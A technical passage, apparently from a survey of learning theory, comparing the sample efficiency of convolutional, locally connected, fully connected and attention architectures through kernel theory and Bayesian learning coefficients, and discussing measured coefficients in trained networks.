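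A convolutional network with windows of q bits avoids the search. A window has only 2^q possible contents, or 1,024 for q = 10. With about 95,000 random filters, the first layer almost surely responds differently to each possible content, so the last layer only has to learn which contents at which position go with which label. When q is about log₂ d, the network's size and training time are polynomial in d. The first-layer weights barely move in the proof, so this advantage doesn't depend on feature learning.

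The argument does not depend on weight sharing, so it also applies to locally connected networks. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz confirmed this by training networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on rows of handwritten digits, labeled by the parity of the three central digits. The convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every row length, and the locally connected network was clearly better. The fully connected network got worse as the rows grew longer and was at chance with 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

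### Convolutional kernels

Since part of the advantage survives without feature learning, kernel theory can describe it. Write xᵢ for the i-th patch of x and Θ_FC for the tangent kernel of a fully connected network that takes one patch as its input. For one hidden layer and k patches, the locally connected network's kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/k) Σᵢ Θ_FC(xᵢ, x′ᵢ),

and a convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions has

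Θ(x, x′) = (1/k²) Σᵢⱼ Θ_FC(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

The first formula compares patches only at the same position, while the second compares every patch with every other. Neither contains a similarity between whole inputs.

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, computed learning curves for these kernels. Their targets are sums of random functions that each depend on t neighbouring inputs, with an exponent ρ that is larger for smoother functions. If the kernel's patches have q ≥ t inputs and the target isn't too smooth for the kernel, the squared error falls as

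n^(−ρ/q).

The exponent follows from counting eigenfunctions, which are waves on patches of q inputs. The number of waves with frequency below f grows as f^q, so n examples are enough to learn frequencies up to about n^(1/q). The total squared size of the part of the target above frequency f is proportional to f^(−ρ), and substituting n^(1/q) for f gives n^(−ρ/q).

A fully connected network corresponds to a single patch with q = d. If ρ = 1 and the input has nine numbers, as in most of the experiments, halving the error takes 512 times as much data with the fully connected kernel and eight times as much with patches of three. If the input has 1,024 numbers, patches of three still take eight times as much data, while the fully connected kernel would take 2^1,024 times as much.

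Weight sharing doesn't change the exponent of the learning curve. For a target that uses the same function at every position, a locally connected kernel needs k times as many examples as a convolutional one to reach the same error, because it learns the function separately at each of the k positions. If the kernel's patches are smaller than the target's, the error stops falling at a positive value. If they are larger, the exponent depends on the kernel's patch size, not the target's, because a fixed kernel can't learn to ignore the irrelevant inputs in each patch.

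The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but the predicted exponents matched simulations with a few hundred examples or more. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) restates the result and links the benefit to compositional data, meaning targets that combine functions of a few variables each.

Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, proved a version for inputs that are random lists of +1 and −1. The target applies the same degree-ℓ polynomial to every window of q neighbouring inputs and adds up the results. Pooling averages a filter's responses over nearby positions.

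| Kernel | Examples needed, up to constants | For d = 1,024, q = 9, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 1,073,741,824 |
| Full-length filters, pooling over all positions | d^(ℓ−1) | 1,048,576 |
| Windows of q, no pooling | d q^(ℓ−1) | 82,944 |
| Windows of q, pooling over 8 positions | d q^(ℓ−1)/8 | 10,368 |
| Windows of q, pooling over all positions | q^(ℓ−1) | 81 |

The network in the third row shares its filters, but each position has its own output weight. Its kernel has the same form as a locally connected network's, so weight sharing makes no difference in this limit unless the network also pools. Pooling over only a few positions favors functions that change little when the input shifts slightly.

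Pooling over all positions reduces the data needed by a factor of d for a polynomial of any degree, whereas locality reduces it by (d/q)^(ℓ−1), which grows with the degree ℓ. Favero and colleagues therefore credit locality, not weight sharing, with making high-dimensional targets learnable. But for d = 1,024, weight sharing still has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in data, which lowers the error about tenfold if the error falls as n^(−1/3). Constants like this determine which of two architectures with the same exponent has the lower error.

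A one-layer convolutional kernel can learn only sums of functions of single patches. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, showed that depth removes this restriction. In a network with filter sizes 3, 2 and 2, units in successive layers see patches of 3, 6 and 12 inputs. The kernel's eigenfunctions fall into groups that match these patch sizes, and those with the largest eigenvalues are smooth functions of small patches. The guaranteed learning-curve exponent depends on the size of the smallest patch that contains every input the target uses. Unlike the one-layer kernel, the deep kernel adapts to the target's scale, although its features remain fixed.

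The theory assumes non-overlapping patches and no pooling. Cagnetta and colleagues consider these differences from standard convolutional networks unimportant, because LeNet reached 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with these changes and 62% without them. The nine-point loss is not negligible, but the modified network keeps most of the accuracy.

Convolutional kernels also do well on real images. Misiakiewicz and Mei cite CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 80.9% for a one-layer convolutional kernel and 88.2% for a three-layer one, against 99% for the best convolutional networks at the time. The fully connected network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment reached 52%. The training conditions differ too much to calculate exact contributions, but fixed features with the right architecture clearly account for much of the gap between 52% and 99%.

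### Attention and targets with few relevant inputs

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no small windows and no built-in information about which positions are neighbours. A self-attention layer takes one vector for each position. For each position, it scores every position in the sequence, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the vectors using those weights.

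*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) bounds the covering number of a self-attention layer whose weight matrices have limited size. The covering number, also used in Muta and Imaizumi's bound, is the number of functions needed to approximate every function the layer can compute. For n examples of length T, its logarithm grows no faster than log(nT).

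The weak dependence on T comes from the averaging. If a small change in the weight matrices changes the score at every position, the output changes by at most about the largest of these score changes, not by their sum. So it is enough to approximate a linear function on all nT vectors at once, and the logarithm of the covering number for that grows with log(nT). Standard theorems convert this result into a bound on the gap between training and test error. Lengthening the sequence from 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions doubles log T, so the guarantee requires roughly twice as many examples.

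Attention can also represent useful functions within these limits. Suppose a label depends on s of T bits. An attention layer can put nearly all its weight on those s positions, and a feedforward network after it can memorize the label for each of the 2^s combinations. Edelman and colleagues call this "sparse variable creation". The memorizing part grows exponentially with s, so the guarantee is useful only when s is much smaller than log T.

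In the main experiment, the label was the logical AND of three of the T input bits, and the transformer had to learn which three. For T = 400 there are about 10.6 million possible triples, so a learner needs at least 23 labels to tell them apart. A run with 100 examples overfitted, while a run with 200 found the right rule. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than T, as the theory predicts. Transformers also learned the parity of three bits among 10, 15 or 20. Their accuracy stayed at chance for a long period, then jumped abruptly.

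Compared with a convolutional layer, attention favors targets that depend on a few inputs at any positions, not just neighboring ones. Specifying these inputs takes little extra information. With 1,024 positions, there are 1,024 windows of three neighbors and about 178 million possible triples, so choosing a triple takes about 27 bits instead of 10. Finding the triple by gradient descent may still be slow, as the parity results for fully connected networks suggest.

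The logarithmic bound holds for fixed positional vectors, which the model adds to its inputs to mark their order. If training can change these vectors, as in many transformers, the logarithm of the covering number may grow in proportion to T. The bound is also an upper limit on one architecture's capacity, with no matching lower limit for others, so it doesn't prove that transformers need fewer examples than convolutional networks on any task.

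On the images with two lit pixels, however, a convolutional network can need fewer examples than a transformer. The label depends on which positions are neighbours, and a transformer that treats each pixel as a position has to learn this from the data. If its positional vectors start as independent random draws, reordering the pixels changes nothing on average, so the lower bound of d/10 examples applies to it as well. A convolutional network needs about nine. The bound would not apply to a transformer whose positional vectors already encode distance.

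### When more data favors the less restricted network

In each theoretical comparison so far, the target suited the more restricted network, so that network performed better at every sample size. If the restriction is slightly wrong for the target, the ranking can change with the amount of data.

Suppose someone fits the running example with a convolution of length five instead of nine, and the squares of the four missing weights add up to 1% of the noise variance. The error then can't fall below 5.12, however much data there is. Least squares with an unrestricted matrix has an error of 524,288/(n − 1,025), which is much larger for small n but drops below 5.12 at about n = 103,000. With fewer samples than that, the convolution is the better choice even though it is too short, because the unrestricted network has too many weights to estimate well.

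Image classifiers have shown a similar reversal. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and applies attention to them. Trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. Hugo Touvron and colleagues soon reported that stronger data augmentation and other training changes made vision transformers competitive on ImageNet alone, so the amount of data they need to match convolutional networks depends on the training method.

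The reversal fits the idea that locality is a good but imperfect description of photographs. It doesn't prove this, because the architectures differ in other ways and a large network's optimizer may use extra data differently. The sample-complexity results above don't predict how many images a vision transformer needs to catch up, because that would require a measure of how far real images depart from the convolutional assumptions.

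### Whether natural data suit the architecture

All these theorems assume a target chosen to suit a convolutional network or a transformer. They establish how much a matching architecture saves, but not whether targets for photographs or sentences are of that kind.

Favero and colleagues found some evidence for the match on CIFAR-10, where locally connected kernels with smaller patches had steeper learning curves, as the theory predicts for local targets. However, Cagnetta and colleagues found a limit to how much locality and hierarchy can explain. They generated targets with randomly initialized deep convolutional networks and trained another such network on them in the kernel regime. The learner had the same hierarchical structure as the targets, but its error fell at a rate set by the full input dimension, which is extremely slow for large inputs. If such kernels can learn natural images,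 their targets on these images must be simpler than typical functions of a deep convolutional network.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show that, in their setting, it is hard for a learner to discover the right architecture by itself. If the order of the input bits is unknown, finding q relevant neighbours is the same problem as finding any q relevant bits, and the best known algorithm takes d^(O(log d)) steps when q is about log d. Searching over architectures doesn't help, because no architecture in the search has information about the order. In a convolutional network for images, the designer supplies that information by arranging the pixels in a grid.

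## Whether learning coefficients explain why one architecture beats another

Each architecture result so far needed its own proof, about rotations, gradients or kernel eigenfunctions. The learning coefficient λ could replace these proofs with one number for each pair of architecture and target. With enough data, the architecture with the lower λ for a given target would predict better. This works in the running example, but the result there doesn't depend on singularities, and a small mismatch between architecture and target can reverse the ranking.

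### λ in the running example

The three linear learners of the running example are regular models, because different weights always give different matrices and the loss rises quadratically in every direction. For the convolution, the excess loss is 512/σ² times the sum of the squared errors in the nine filter weights. For all three learners, λ is therefore half the number of weights, and the Bayesian information criterion would assign the same penalties.

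| Linear learner | λ | λ/n at n = 100 | Actual error at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, filter of 9 | 4.5 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Locally connected, windows of 9 | 4,608 | 46 | 51 |
| Fully connected | 524,288 | 5,243 | 517 |

A singular version of the fully connected learner does barely better. Suppose it has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so that it multiplies two matrices. Its λ is below 524,288 only if the target matrix has less than full rank. A filter of length nine can cancel at most eight of the 1,024 frequencies, so its matrix has a rank of at least 1,016, and Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula then gives a λ of at least 524,280. Singularity helps this network when the target matrix has low rank, but the matrix of such a short filter has nearly full rank.

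The ratios between the three coefficients match the proved gaps in sample complexity. Weight sharing divides λ by 1,024, the number of positions, and locality divides it by about 114, the ratio of inputs to window size. In Lahoti and colleagues' signal-finding task, the reductions in sample complexity follow the same two ratios when patches are large. The proofs cover nonlinear networks and sample sizes at which λ/n is a poor approximation of the error. At n = 100, for example, the fully connected learner's error is 10 times the locally connected learner's, rather than the 114 times that λ/n implies.

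### A target that is almost a convolution

Now suppose that the nine filter weights drift slightly from one position to the next, so that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the best single filter is 0.01 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). This is a small departure, since the squared differences over all the matrix entries add up to 2% of the noise variance in one output.

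The convolutional learner's error is now about 0.01 + 4.5/n. The other two learners can still represent the truth exactly.

| Examples n | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0105 | 0.461 | 58.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0046 | 0.525 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00005 | 0.0052 |

The locally connected learner overtakes the convolutional one at about 460,000 examples, and the fully connected learner does so at about 52 million. In general, if one learner has the lower coefficient and the other has the lower misfit (the divergence K₀ that remains with unlimited data), they cross at

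n = (difference in λ) / (difference in K₀).

The kind of departure matters as well as its size. If the outputs instead depended weakly on distant inputs, the locally connected learner would have the same misfit as the convolution, 0.01, so it would never overtake it. The fully connected learner would overtake both at about 52 million examples.

Ranking two architectures therefore requires both the misfit and λ. With unlimited data, the architecture with the smaller misfit ranks higher, and λ matters only if the misfits are equal. At any finite n, the ranking depends on how n times the difference in misfit compares with the difference in λ.

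Between 52 million and roughly 1.1 billion examples, choosing the architecture by free energy would select the convolution, even though the fully connected learner predicts better. If we keep only the leading terms, the convolution's free energy exceeds the fully connected learner's once 0.01n is greater than about 524,000 log n, which happens near 1.1 billion examples. The prior would shift this figure. The crossing comes so late because the free energy adds up the prediction errors at every smaller sample size, and the fully connected learner predicts very badly at first.

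Vision transformers, which overtook convolutional networks only with large pre-training sets, may be a real case of such a crossing. A higher λ and a lower misfit for the transformers would produce this pattern, but the crossing point determines only the ratio of the two differences. A crossing at 14 million images fits a misfit difference of 0.01 nats with a λ difference of 140,000 as well as it fits 0.1 nats with 1.4 million. The formula also assumes that test images come from the training distribution. In the original experiments, which *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reviews, researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained networks on smaller datasets and measured accuracy on those.

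The training procedure also affects which architecture does better, although neither λ nor the misfit depends on it. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) reports later work in which ResNets (a standard type of convolutional network) trained with modern procedures reached accuracy similar to the transformers'.

### Surplus layers in a fully connected network

Many weights in nonlinear networks are redundant, and the learning coefficient λ can be far below half the number of weights. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, bound λ for fully connected ReLU networks when a smaller network of the same kind generated the data. They bound the free energy directly because ReLU is not analytic, so the usual theorem does not apply.

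The argument bounds λ by counting the weights that the data constrain. The expected free energy is at most nS minus the logarithm of the integral of e^(−nK(w)), weighted by the prior, over any set of weights. If K(w) is at most a constant divided by n on that set, the integral is at least a constant times the set's volume. Each weight that must stay within 1/√n of a particular value multiplies this volume by about 1/√n, which adds ½ log n to the bound. Each weight that can move anywhere in a fixed interval adds only a constant. The bound on λ is therefore half the number of constrained weights.

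If a surplus unit's incoming weights and bias are negative, it always outputs zero, because it receives only nonnegative numbers from the layer before. Its incoming weights can then take any negative values, and its outgoing weights any values at all, without changing the network's output. In the first hidden layer the inputs may be negative, but a sufficiently negative bias has the same effect if the inputs are bounded. For unbounded inputs, the bound has an extra term that grows with the number of surplus units in that layer.

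Surplus layers also do not raise the upper bound on λ. If a layer's weight matrix is close to the identity, with small positive entries elsewhere and positive biases, every unit receives a positive number and ReLU changes nothing. The layer then only multiplies its input by an invertible matrix and adds a constant. The final layer can undo this, so the surplus layer's weights can vary over a fixed region without changing the network's output. For bounded inputs, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the generating network, however deep and wide the learner is.

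A bound on the free energy does not by itself bound how much the free energy rises with each added example, so Nagayasu and Watanabe claim a corresponding bound of λ/n on the error only if the error has an expansion of that form.

### Surplus layers in a convolutional network

Nagayasu and Watanabe show in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (2023) that convolutional layers behave differently. Their networks apply 3 × 3 filters and ReLU several times, average each filter's responses over all positions, and pass the averages to fully connected layers that output class probabilities. The data again come from a smaller network of the same kind.

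A surplus convolution that blurs its input is hard to undo. The inverse of a 3 × 3 filter is generally not a 3 × 3 filter, so the next convolution can't reverse the blur, and the fully connected layers receive only averages. The proof therefore makes each surplus layer copy its input exactly. In the filter for each channel, the centre weight for that channel is 1 and all the other weights are 0. If the last convolution of the generating network has H\* filters, this pins (9H\* + 1)H\* numbers in every surplus layer. With P\* parameters in the generating network and s surplus layers, the bound is

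λ ≤ ½ [P\* + s(9H\* + 1)H\*].

For H\* = 64, each surplus layer adds 18,464. (Nagayasu and Watanabe's conference version prints the learner's number of filters in place of H\*, but the values in its table match only H\*.)

Surplus layers may add less to λ than this. They come just before the averaging step, and a blur that moves part of a response to a neighbouring pixel doesn't change the average unless it pushes that part off the edge of the image. Only edge effects therefore constrain the eight weights around the centre of each filter. The fully connected layers can also undo small changes to the centre weights and the biases. A surplus layer then adds at most 4(H\*)² to λ, which is 16 instead of 19 when H\* = 2. On a 224 × 224 image fewer than 2% of the pixels lie on the edge, so determining the eight surrounding weights would take a great deal of data, yet they count in full toward λ.

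Skip connections that span two or more convolutions keep λ at or below P\*/2 at any depth. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to what a later layer computes, just before the later layer's ReLU. The convolutions between those two layers can have negative weights and biases and output zero, while the earlier output passes along the skip. A positive bias in the later layer adds a constant, which the fully connected layers subtract. The data therefore don't constrain the surplus weights, so these weights don't raise the bound on λ.

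Nagayasu and Watanabe conclude that, as the learner gets deeper, the network with skip connections eventually has the lower free energy for every generating network. Its free energy stays the same as layers are added, while that of the network without skip connections rises. When the learner has no surplus layers, either type can have the lower free energy, depending on the generating network. However, the theorems give only upper bounds on the learning coefficient λ, and a bound that rises with depth does not prove that λ does, so the ranking is plausible but unproved.

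### The measured errors

To test the bounds, they trained a network with one convolution and two filters on 4 × 4 images from two classes and used it to generate the labels. The networks that learned from these labels had four filters per layer and one, two or three convolutions. For each one, they averaged the predictions of 1,000 samples drawn by Langevin dynamics, measured the error of the average on 10,000 new examples, and repeated the procedure ten times.

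| Learner | Half the parameters | Bound on λ | n × measured error (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolution | 25 | 13 | 16.0 (1.9) |
| Two convolutions, no skip | 99 | 32 | 10.0 (0.9) |
| Three convolutions, no skip | 173 | 51 | 58.4 (2.3) |
| Two convolutions, with skip | 99 | 13 | 11.4 (2.3) |
| Three convolutions, with skip | 173 | 13 | 15.6 (1.2) |

All five measured values are below half the parameter count, but three exceed the theoretical bound of 13, by 1.6 to 3.2 standard errors. That bound can be lowered to 10.5, because rescaling each of the two filters, or adding the same amount to both class scores, leaves the generating network's function unchanged.

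Nagayasu and Watanabe don't discuss the three excesses separately. They comment on a different anomaly, the fall from 16.0 to 10.0 when the learner without skip connections gains a second convolution. They attribute it to the sampler, which generally needs a long run to converge in a model with many parameters. Poor sampling could explain the excesses too. Nagayasu and Watanabe don't report the number of training examples, so n may have been too small for λ/n to be accurate.

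The comparison between networks with and without skip connections has a more serious problem. Each skip spans a single convolution, and by the paper's definition, such a layer adds its input to the output of the convolution and then applies ReLU. This is equivalent to adding 1 to the centre weight that connects each channel to itself, so the two types of network can compute exactly the same functions, with those weights shifted by 1. The prior on the weights has a standard deviation of 100, so this shift barely changes the prior density.

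The two types therefore have the same λ, and an exact sampler would give almost the same test error for both. The proof of the bound of 13 needs a convolution inside the skip that can switch off, so it doesn't cover these networks. With two convolutions, the measured values of λ are close, at 10.0 and 11.4. With three, they are 58.4 and 15.6, and so large a difference must come from how the sampler moved through the weights. The theorem may still be right for longer skips, but this experiment does not test it.

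### What redundant weights cost

The theorems show the strongest argument for λ, which is that redundant weights increase it only when they affect the learner. On the data from that experiment, a convolutional learner with four filters per layer and 64 surplus convolutions, arranged in pairs with a skip over each pair, has 9,522 parameters but a λ of at most 13. A fully connected network with one hidden layer needs a unit for each filter at each of the 16 positions to reproduce the same function, for a total of 32 units and 610 parameters. If the creases of all 32 units fall where there are inputs, 545 independent parameter directions change the function, and λ is 272.5. Choosing by parameter count would favor the fully connected network, but with enough data, a Bayesian learner with the convolutional network would have an error at least 20 times smaller.

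How much surplus units add to the upper bound on the learning coefficient λ depends on the activation function. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives a counting rule for smooth functions such as swish, which resembles ReLU but is not exactly zero over any range of inputs. When the surplus units' incoming weights are near zero, their effect on the output is a sum of linear terms, quadratic terms and so on. Each linear term the units can control uses one incoming weight, and each quadratic term uses two. The count stops when the incoming weights run out or the number of terms reaches the number of outgoing weights, and each counted term adds ½ to the bound.

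Suppose a swish network without biases has ten inputs, ten outputs and 60 hidden units, and the true function needs only ten of those units. The 50 surplus units have 500 incoming weights, which cover the 100 linear terms and 200 of the 550 quadratic terms. These units therefore add at most 150 to λ, compared with 500 if each of their 1,000 weights added one half. Surplus ReLU units with biases and bounded inputs would add nothing. For tanh units and a zero target, Watanabe proves a bound on λ that grows more slowly than the width, but with 100 inputs it grows almost in proportion to the width.

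These comparisons are between a bound for one network and a bound or an exact value for another. Proving that an architecture is worse requires a lower bound on its λ, which the count of 545 directions provides for the fully connected network.

### Attention layers and transformers

Nobody appears to have published a learning coefficient for a transformer. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) derives coefficients for deep linear networks and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It attributes the difficulty of deriving them partly to singular points that are not isolated. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) still covers only two-parameter models and describes the literature on learning coefficients as sparse.

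The closest result is for a simplified attention layer. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, study a layer without the step that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. The layer multiplies each input vector by a query matrix and a key matrix to get scores, and by a value matrix to get the vectors that it adds up. With input vectors of length d, output vectors of length d′ and a rows in the query and key matrices, it has 2ad + dd′ parameters. For a ≤ d and sequences of at least two vectors, they prove that the functions it can compute form a set of dimension

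2ad + dd′ − a² − 1.

The missing a² directions come from transforming the keys and undoing the change in the queries, and the last one comes from rescaling the scores and the values in opposite ways.

Henry and colleagues don't calculate λ, but it can be derived for a typical target. The weights that reproduce such a target differ only by these symmetries, so they form a smooth surface, and λ is half the dimension of the set of functions. (*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) uses smooth points like these to obtain upper bounds on λ for other models.) For d = d′ = 64 and a = 16, λ is 2,943.5, which is 4% below 3,072, half the parameter count. If the true output is zero, λ is much lower. The loss then scales with the product of the squared sizes of the score and value matrices, and the reduced-rank formula gives λ = 480. One attention layer's coefficient can therefore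 vary sixfold with the target.

Henry and colleagues prove that when the normalization is restored, different pairs of score and value matrices generally give different functions. This removes the rescaling symmetry and raises λ for a typical target by ½. For deep attention networks without normalization, they also find a symmetry between successive layers, in which one layer transforms its output and the next undoes the change. No comparable result covers the feedforward layers and other parts of a full transformer.

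The single simplified layer can be compared with a more general learner because each of its outputs is a cubic polynomial in the inputs. In Henry and colleagues' smallest example, with two input vectors of length 2 and outputs of length 1, the layer's functions form a five-dimensional set inside a 40-dimensional space of cubic functions. If an attention layer generated the data, λ is 2.5 for the attention learner and 20 for a regression on all the cubic terms. With ten vectors of length 64 and a = 16, the values are 2,943.5 and about 14 billion. The attention layer's λ doesn't change with sequence length, and Edelman and colleagues' bound on attention hardly does. As in the running example, though, this advantage assumes that the target suits the layer. The attention learner couldn't exactly fit a cubic function outside the five-dimensional set.

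Henry and colleagues suggest that their results could explain a bias toward very low-rank functions. The set of functions has singular points only where the score and value matrices both have rank one, or where one of them is zero. Henry and colleagues cite the claim that training is often drawn to such points. The λ/n law supports a weaker conclusion, that a Bayesian learner needs fewer examples when the target has a lower λ.

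Existing estimates of learning coefficients don't explain why one architecture beats another. The transformer studies that *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients* summarizes track the estimate during training or compare attention heads within one model. No published study appears to estimate the learning coefficient λ for a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a transformer trained on the same data.

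Such a comparison would need care because the sampler's errors differ between architectures. In the running example with noise variance 1, the loss has a curvature of 1,024 along each weight of the convolutional learner and 1 along each weight of the fully connected learner. With an ideal sampler, nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 5, the estimates would be 4.5 for the convolutional learner and 449,390 for the fully connected one. Raising the pull to 100 would barely change the first estimate, to 4.49, but would reduce the second to 120,990, from 86% of its true value to 23%. The ranking stays the same here only because the true coefficients are so far apart. Furman and Lau's test on deep linear networks can't show whether the errors are similar for attention and convolution.

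The closest thing to a comparison across architectures measures something other than the learning coefficient. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), training adjusts a small number of latent variables, which a fixed random map turns into the network's weights. Accuracy rises sharply once there are enough latent variables. For a small vision transformer with about 1.8 million parameters, the midpoint of the rise came at 0.02% to 0.18% of the parameter count, or roughly 380 to 3,300 variables. This share was much smaller than for a small fully connected network or a small convolutional network.

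This threshold is loosely related to λ. A random flat surface generally meets the set of good weights once its dimension reaches the number of directions that the data constrain, which is 2λ at a smooth solution. But because the networks differ in size, a smaller share of the parameters does not necessarily mean fewer variables. The threshold also measures whether training succeeds, not how many examples the network needs. It depends strongly on the task, too. For the same transformer, it was 5.1 to 8.7 times higher on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, and which of the two kinds of random map worked better also differed between the datasets.

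### Assumptions behind the ranking

Like the sample-complexity theorems, these comparisons start from a chosen target. The convolutional bound assumes that a convolutional network generated the data, and the attention calculation assumes that an attention layer did. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave the fully connected network's λ unchanged, but the convolutional network would generally no longer be able to fit the target exactly, which could reverse the ranking. The theory can rank the two networks for a given target, but it gives no reason to expect photographs to suit the convolutional one.

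Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound for fully connected networks still holds when no network reproduces the target exactly, provided some network in the class has a misfit that is small compared with 1/n. They regard this as a good property of large networks, which can make the misfit small without increasing the bound. But the bound depends on the size of the approximating network, and the misfit must shrink as n grows. With a million examples, it must be well below a millionth of a nat. If only larger and larger networks achieve this, the bound rises with n, and the error may fall more slowly than 1/n.

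Another limit is that the bound on λ is uninformative at the sample size of CIFAR10. Without skip connections, and with 64 filters in the last convolution of the generating network, ten surplus layers add 184,640 to the bound. Divided by the 50,000 training images, that is 3.7 nats per image, which exceeds the loss of 2.3 nats from guessing uniformly among the ten classes.

Skip connections may instead help by making networks easier to optimize. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that ResNet's designers introduced them because optimizers struggled to reduce the training loss of deep convolutional networks. A network that cannot fit its training data will predict badly whatever its λ, and the Bayesian theory assumes that this problem does not arise. The gap between 58.4 and 15.6 in the experiment fits the optimization explanation better, because the two networks had the same λ.

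The theory could still be tested on the 33-point gap between Inception and the fully connected network on CIFAR10. If both networks had the same misfit and λ/n held at this sample size, the fully connected network's λ would have to be 50,000 higher for its test loss to be one nat higher. Estimates of λ from the two trained networks could contradict this if the sampler's errors were much smaller than 50,000.

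## What measured learning coefficients show in trained networks

Researchers have estimated the local learning coefficient in an image classifier, in small transformers and in an autoencoder with 18 parameters. Almost all of these studies compare training runs of one architecture, or stages within one run, so they can test whether the coefficient follows test error or reflects changes inside a network. They don't rank architectures.

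### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, changing one setting of stochastic gradient descent at a time. Larger learning rates (step sizes), smaller batches and more momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, were associated with lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. Stronger weight decay was also associated with lower estimates. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it did not distinguish them.

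With 50,000 images, the factor n/log n in the estimator is about 4,600, so an estimate of 1,000 means that the average loss of the networks the sampler visits is about 0.22 higher than the trained network's. When a network classifies its training images by a wide margin, its loss rises little under small changes to its weights, so a low estimate may partly reflect a wide margin.

The coefficient followed test accuracy in this experiment but didn't predict the accuracy itself. If the λ/n law applied, a coefficient lower by 1,000 would reduce the test loss by 0.02. Nobody can check this for ResNet18, because its true coefficients are unknown. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing only relative values between similar models.

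The agreement across settings is also weaker evidence than it looks. The random part of the updates grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate divided by the product of the batch size and (1 − momentum). Doubling the learning rate therefore has about the same effect on it as halving the batch size, and all three series may show the effect of more noise. That noise could affect both the estimate and the accuracy without one causing the other.

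Kernel theory predicts almost no difference between these runs if training is lazy and runs to the end. The differences in accuracy are evidence against it here, as was George and colleagues' finding that ResNet18's kernel rotates during ordinary training. Explanations based only on architecture also predict no difference, as does the λ/n law with the global coefficient, because the network and data did not change. Only implicit bias explains why the runs would differ, because noisier updates have more trouble settling where the loss rises steeply. The local coefficient may measure the result of this bias, which comes from the optimizer.

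### Two hidden units and six inputs

The clearest test of the free-energy formula comes from a much smaller network. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, with six inputs and two hidden units. Superposition means storing more features than there are hidden units. Each example has one nonzero input, in a random position and with a value between 0 and 1. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has 12 entries and b has six.

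Each input's column in W is a point in a plane. At the best-known solutions, these points form regular polygons. The five-sided solution represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, though a variant outputs the sixth input's average, 1/12, in place of that input. The six-sided solution represents all six.

Chen and colleagues calculated the loss and the local learning coefficient of each solution exactly. The six-sided solution's coefficient is 3/2 higher than the five-sided one's because the data determine three more parameters, two in W and one in b. The last three columns of the table give the sum of the two leading terms of the free energy, which are λ log n and n times half the squared error.

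| Solution | λ | Mean squared error | n = 300 | n = 1,000 | n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sided | 7 | 0.06874 | 50.2 | 82.7 | 159.2 |
| Five-sided with constant | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 57.8 | 89.6 | 160.8 |
| Six-sided | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 55.7 | 82.8 | 140.3 |

The posterior should therefore favor the five-sided solution with few training examples and the six-sided one with many. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and classified the samples by shape. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples, close to their prediction of about 600. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the results below 400 examples, where they could not classify the samples reliably.

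The two leading terms alone put the switch at about 1,000 rather than 600. Without halving the squared error, they put it at about 450, but the paper's probability model calls for halving it. The prediction of 600 must therefore depend on smaller terms as well. Murfet found that the constant-order term mattered in this small model.

For a Bayesian learner, the calculation predicts when the test loss will drop by about 30%, and sampling confirmed the timing of the switch. The calculation predicted the behavior of stochastic gradient descent less well. With 1,000 training examples, the loss in runs that started near a four-sided solution paused at the values of known solutions and then dropped, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop. Some runs reached the five-sided solution and its variant with the constant, but Chen and colleagues had not seen one move from five sides to six, although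 the six-sided solution has the higher posterior probability at this sample size. The five-sided variant has a squared error 28% higher than the six-sided solution's.

Chen and colleagues propose that every jump in gradient descent has a matching jump in the posterior. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the observed jumps and was inconclusive for those two. Some jumps in the posterior clearly have no matching jump in gradient descent.

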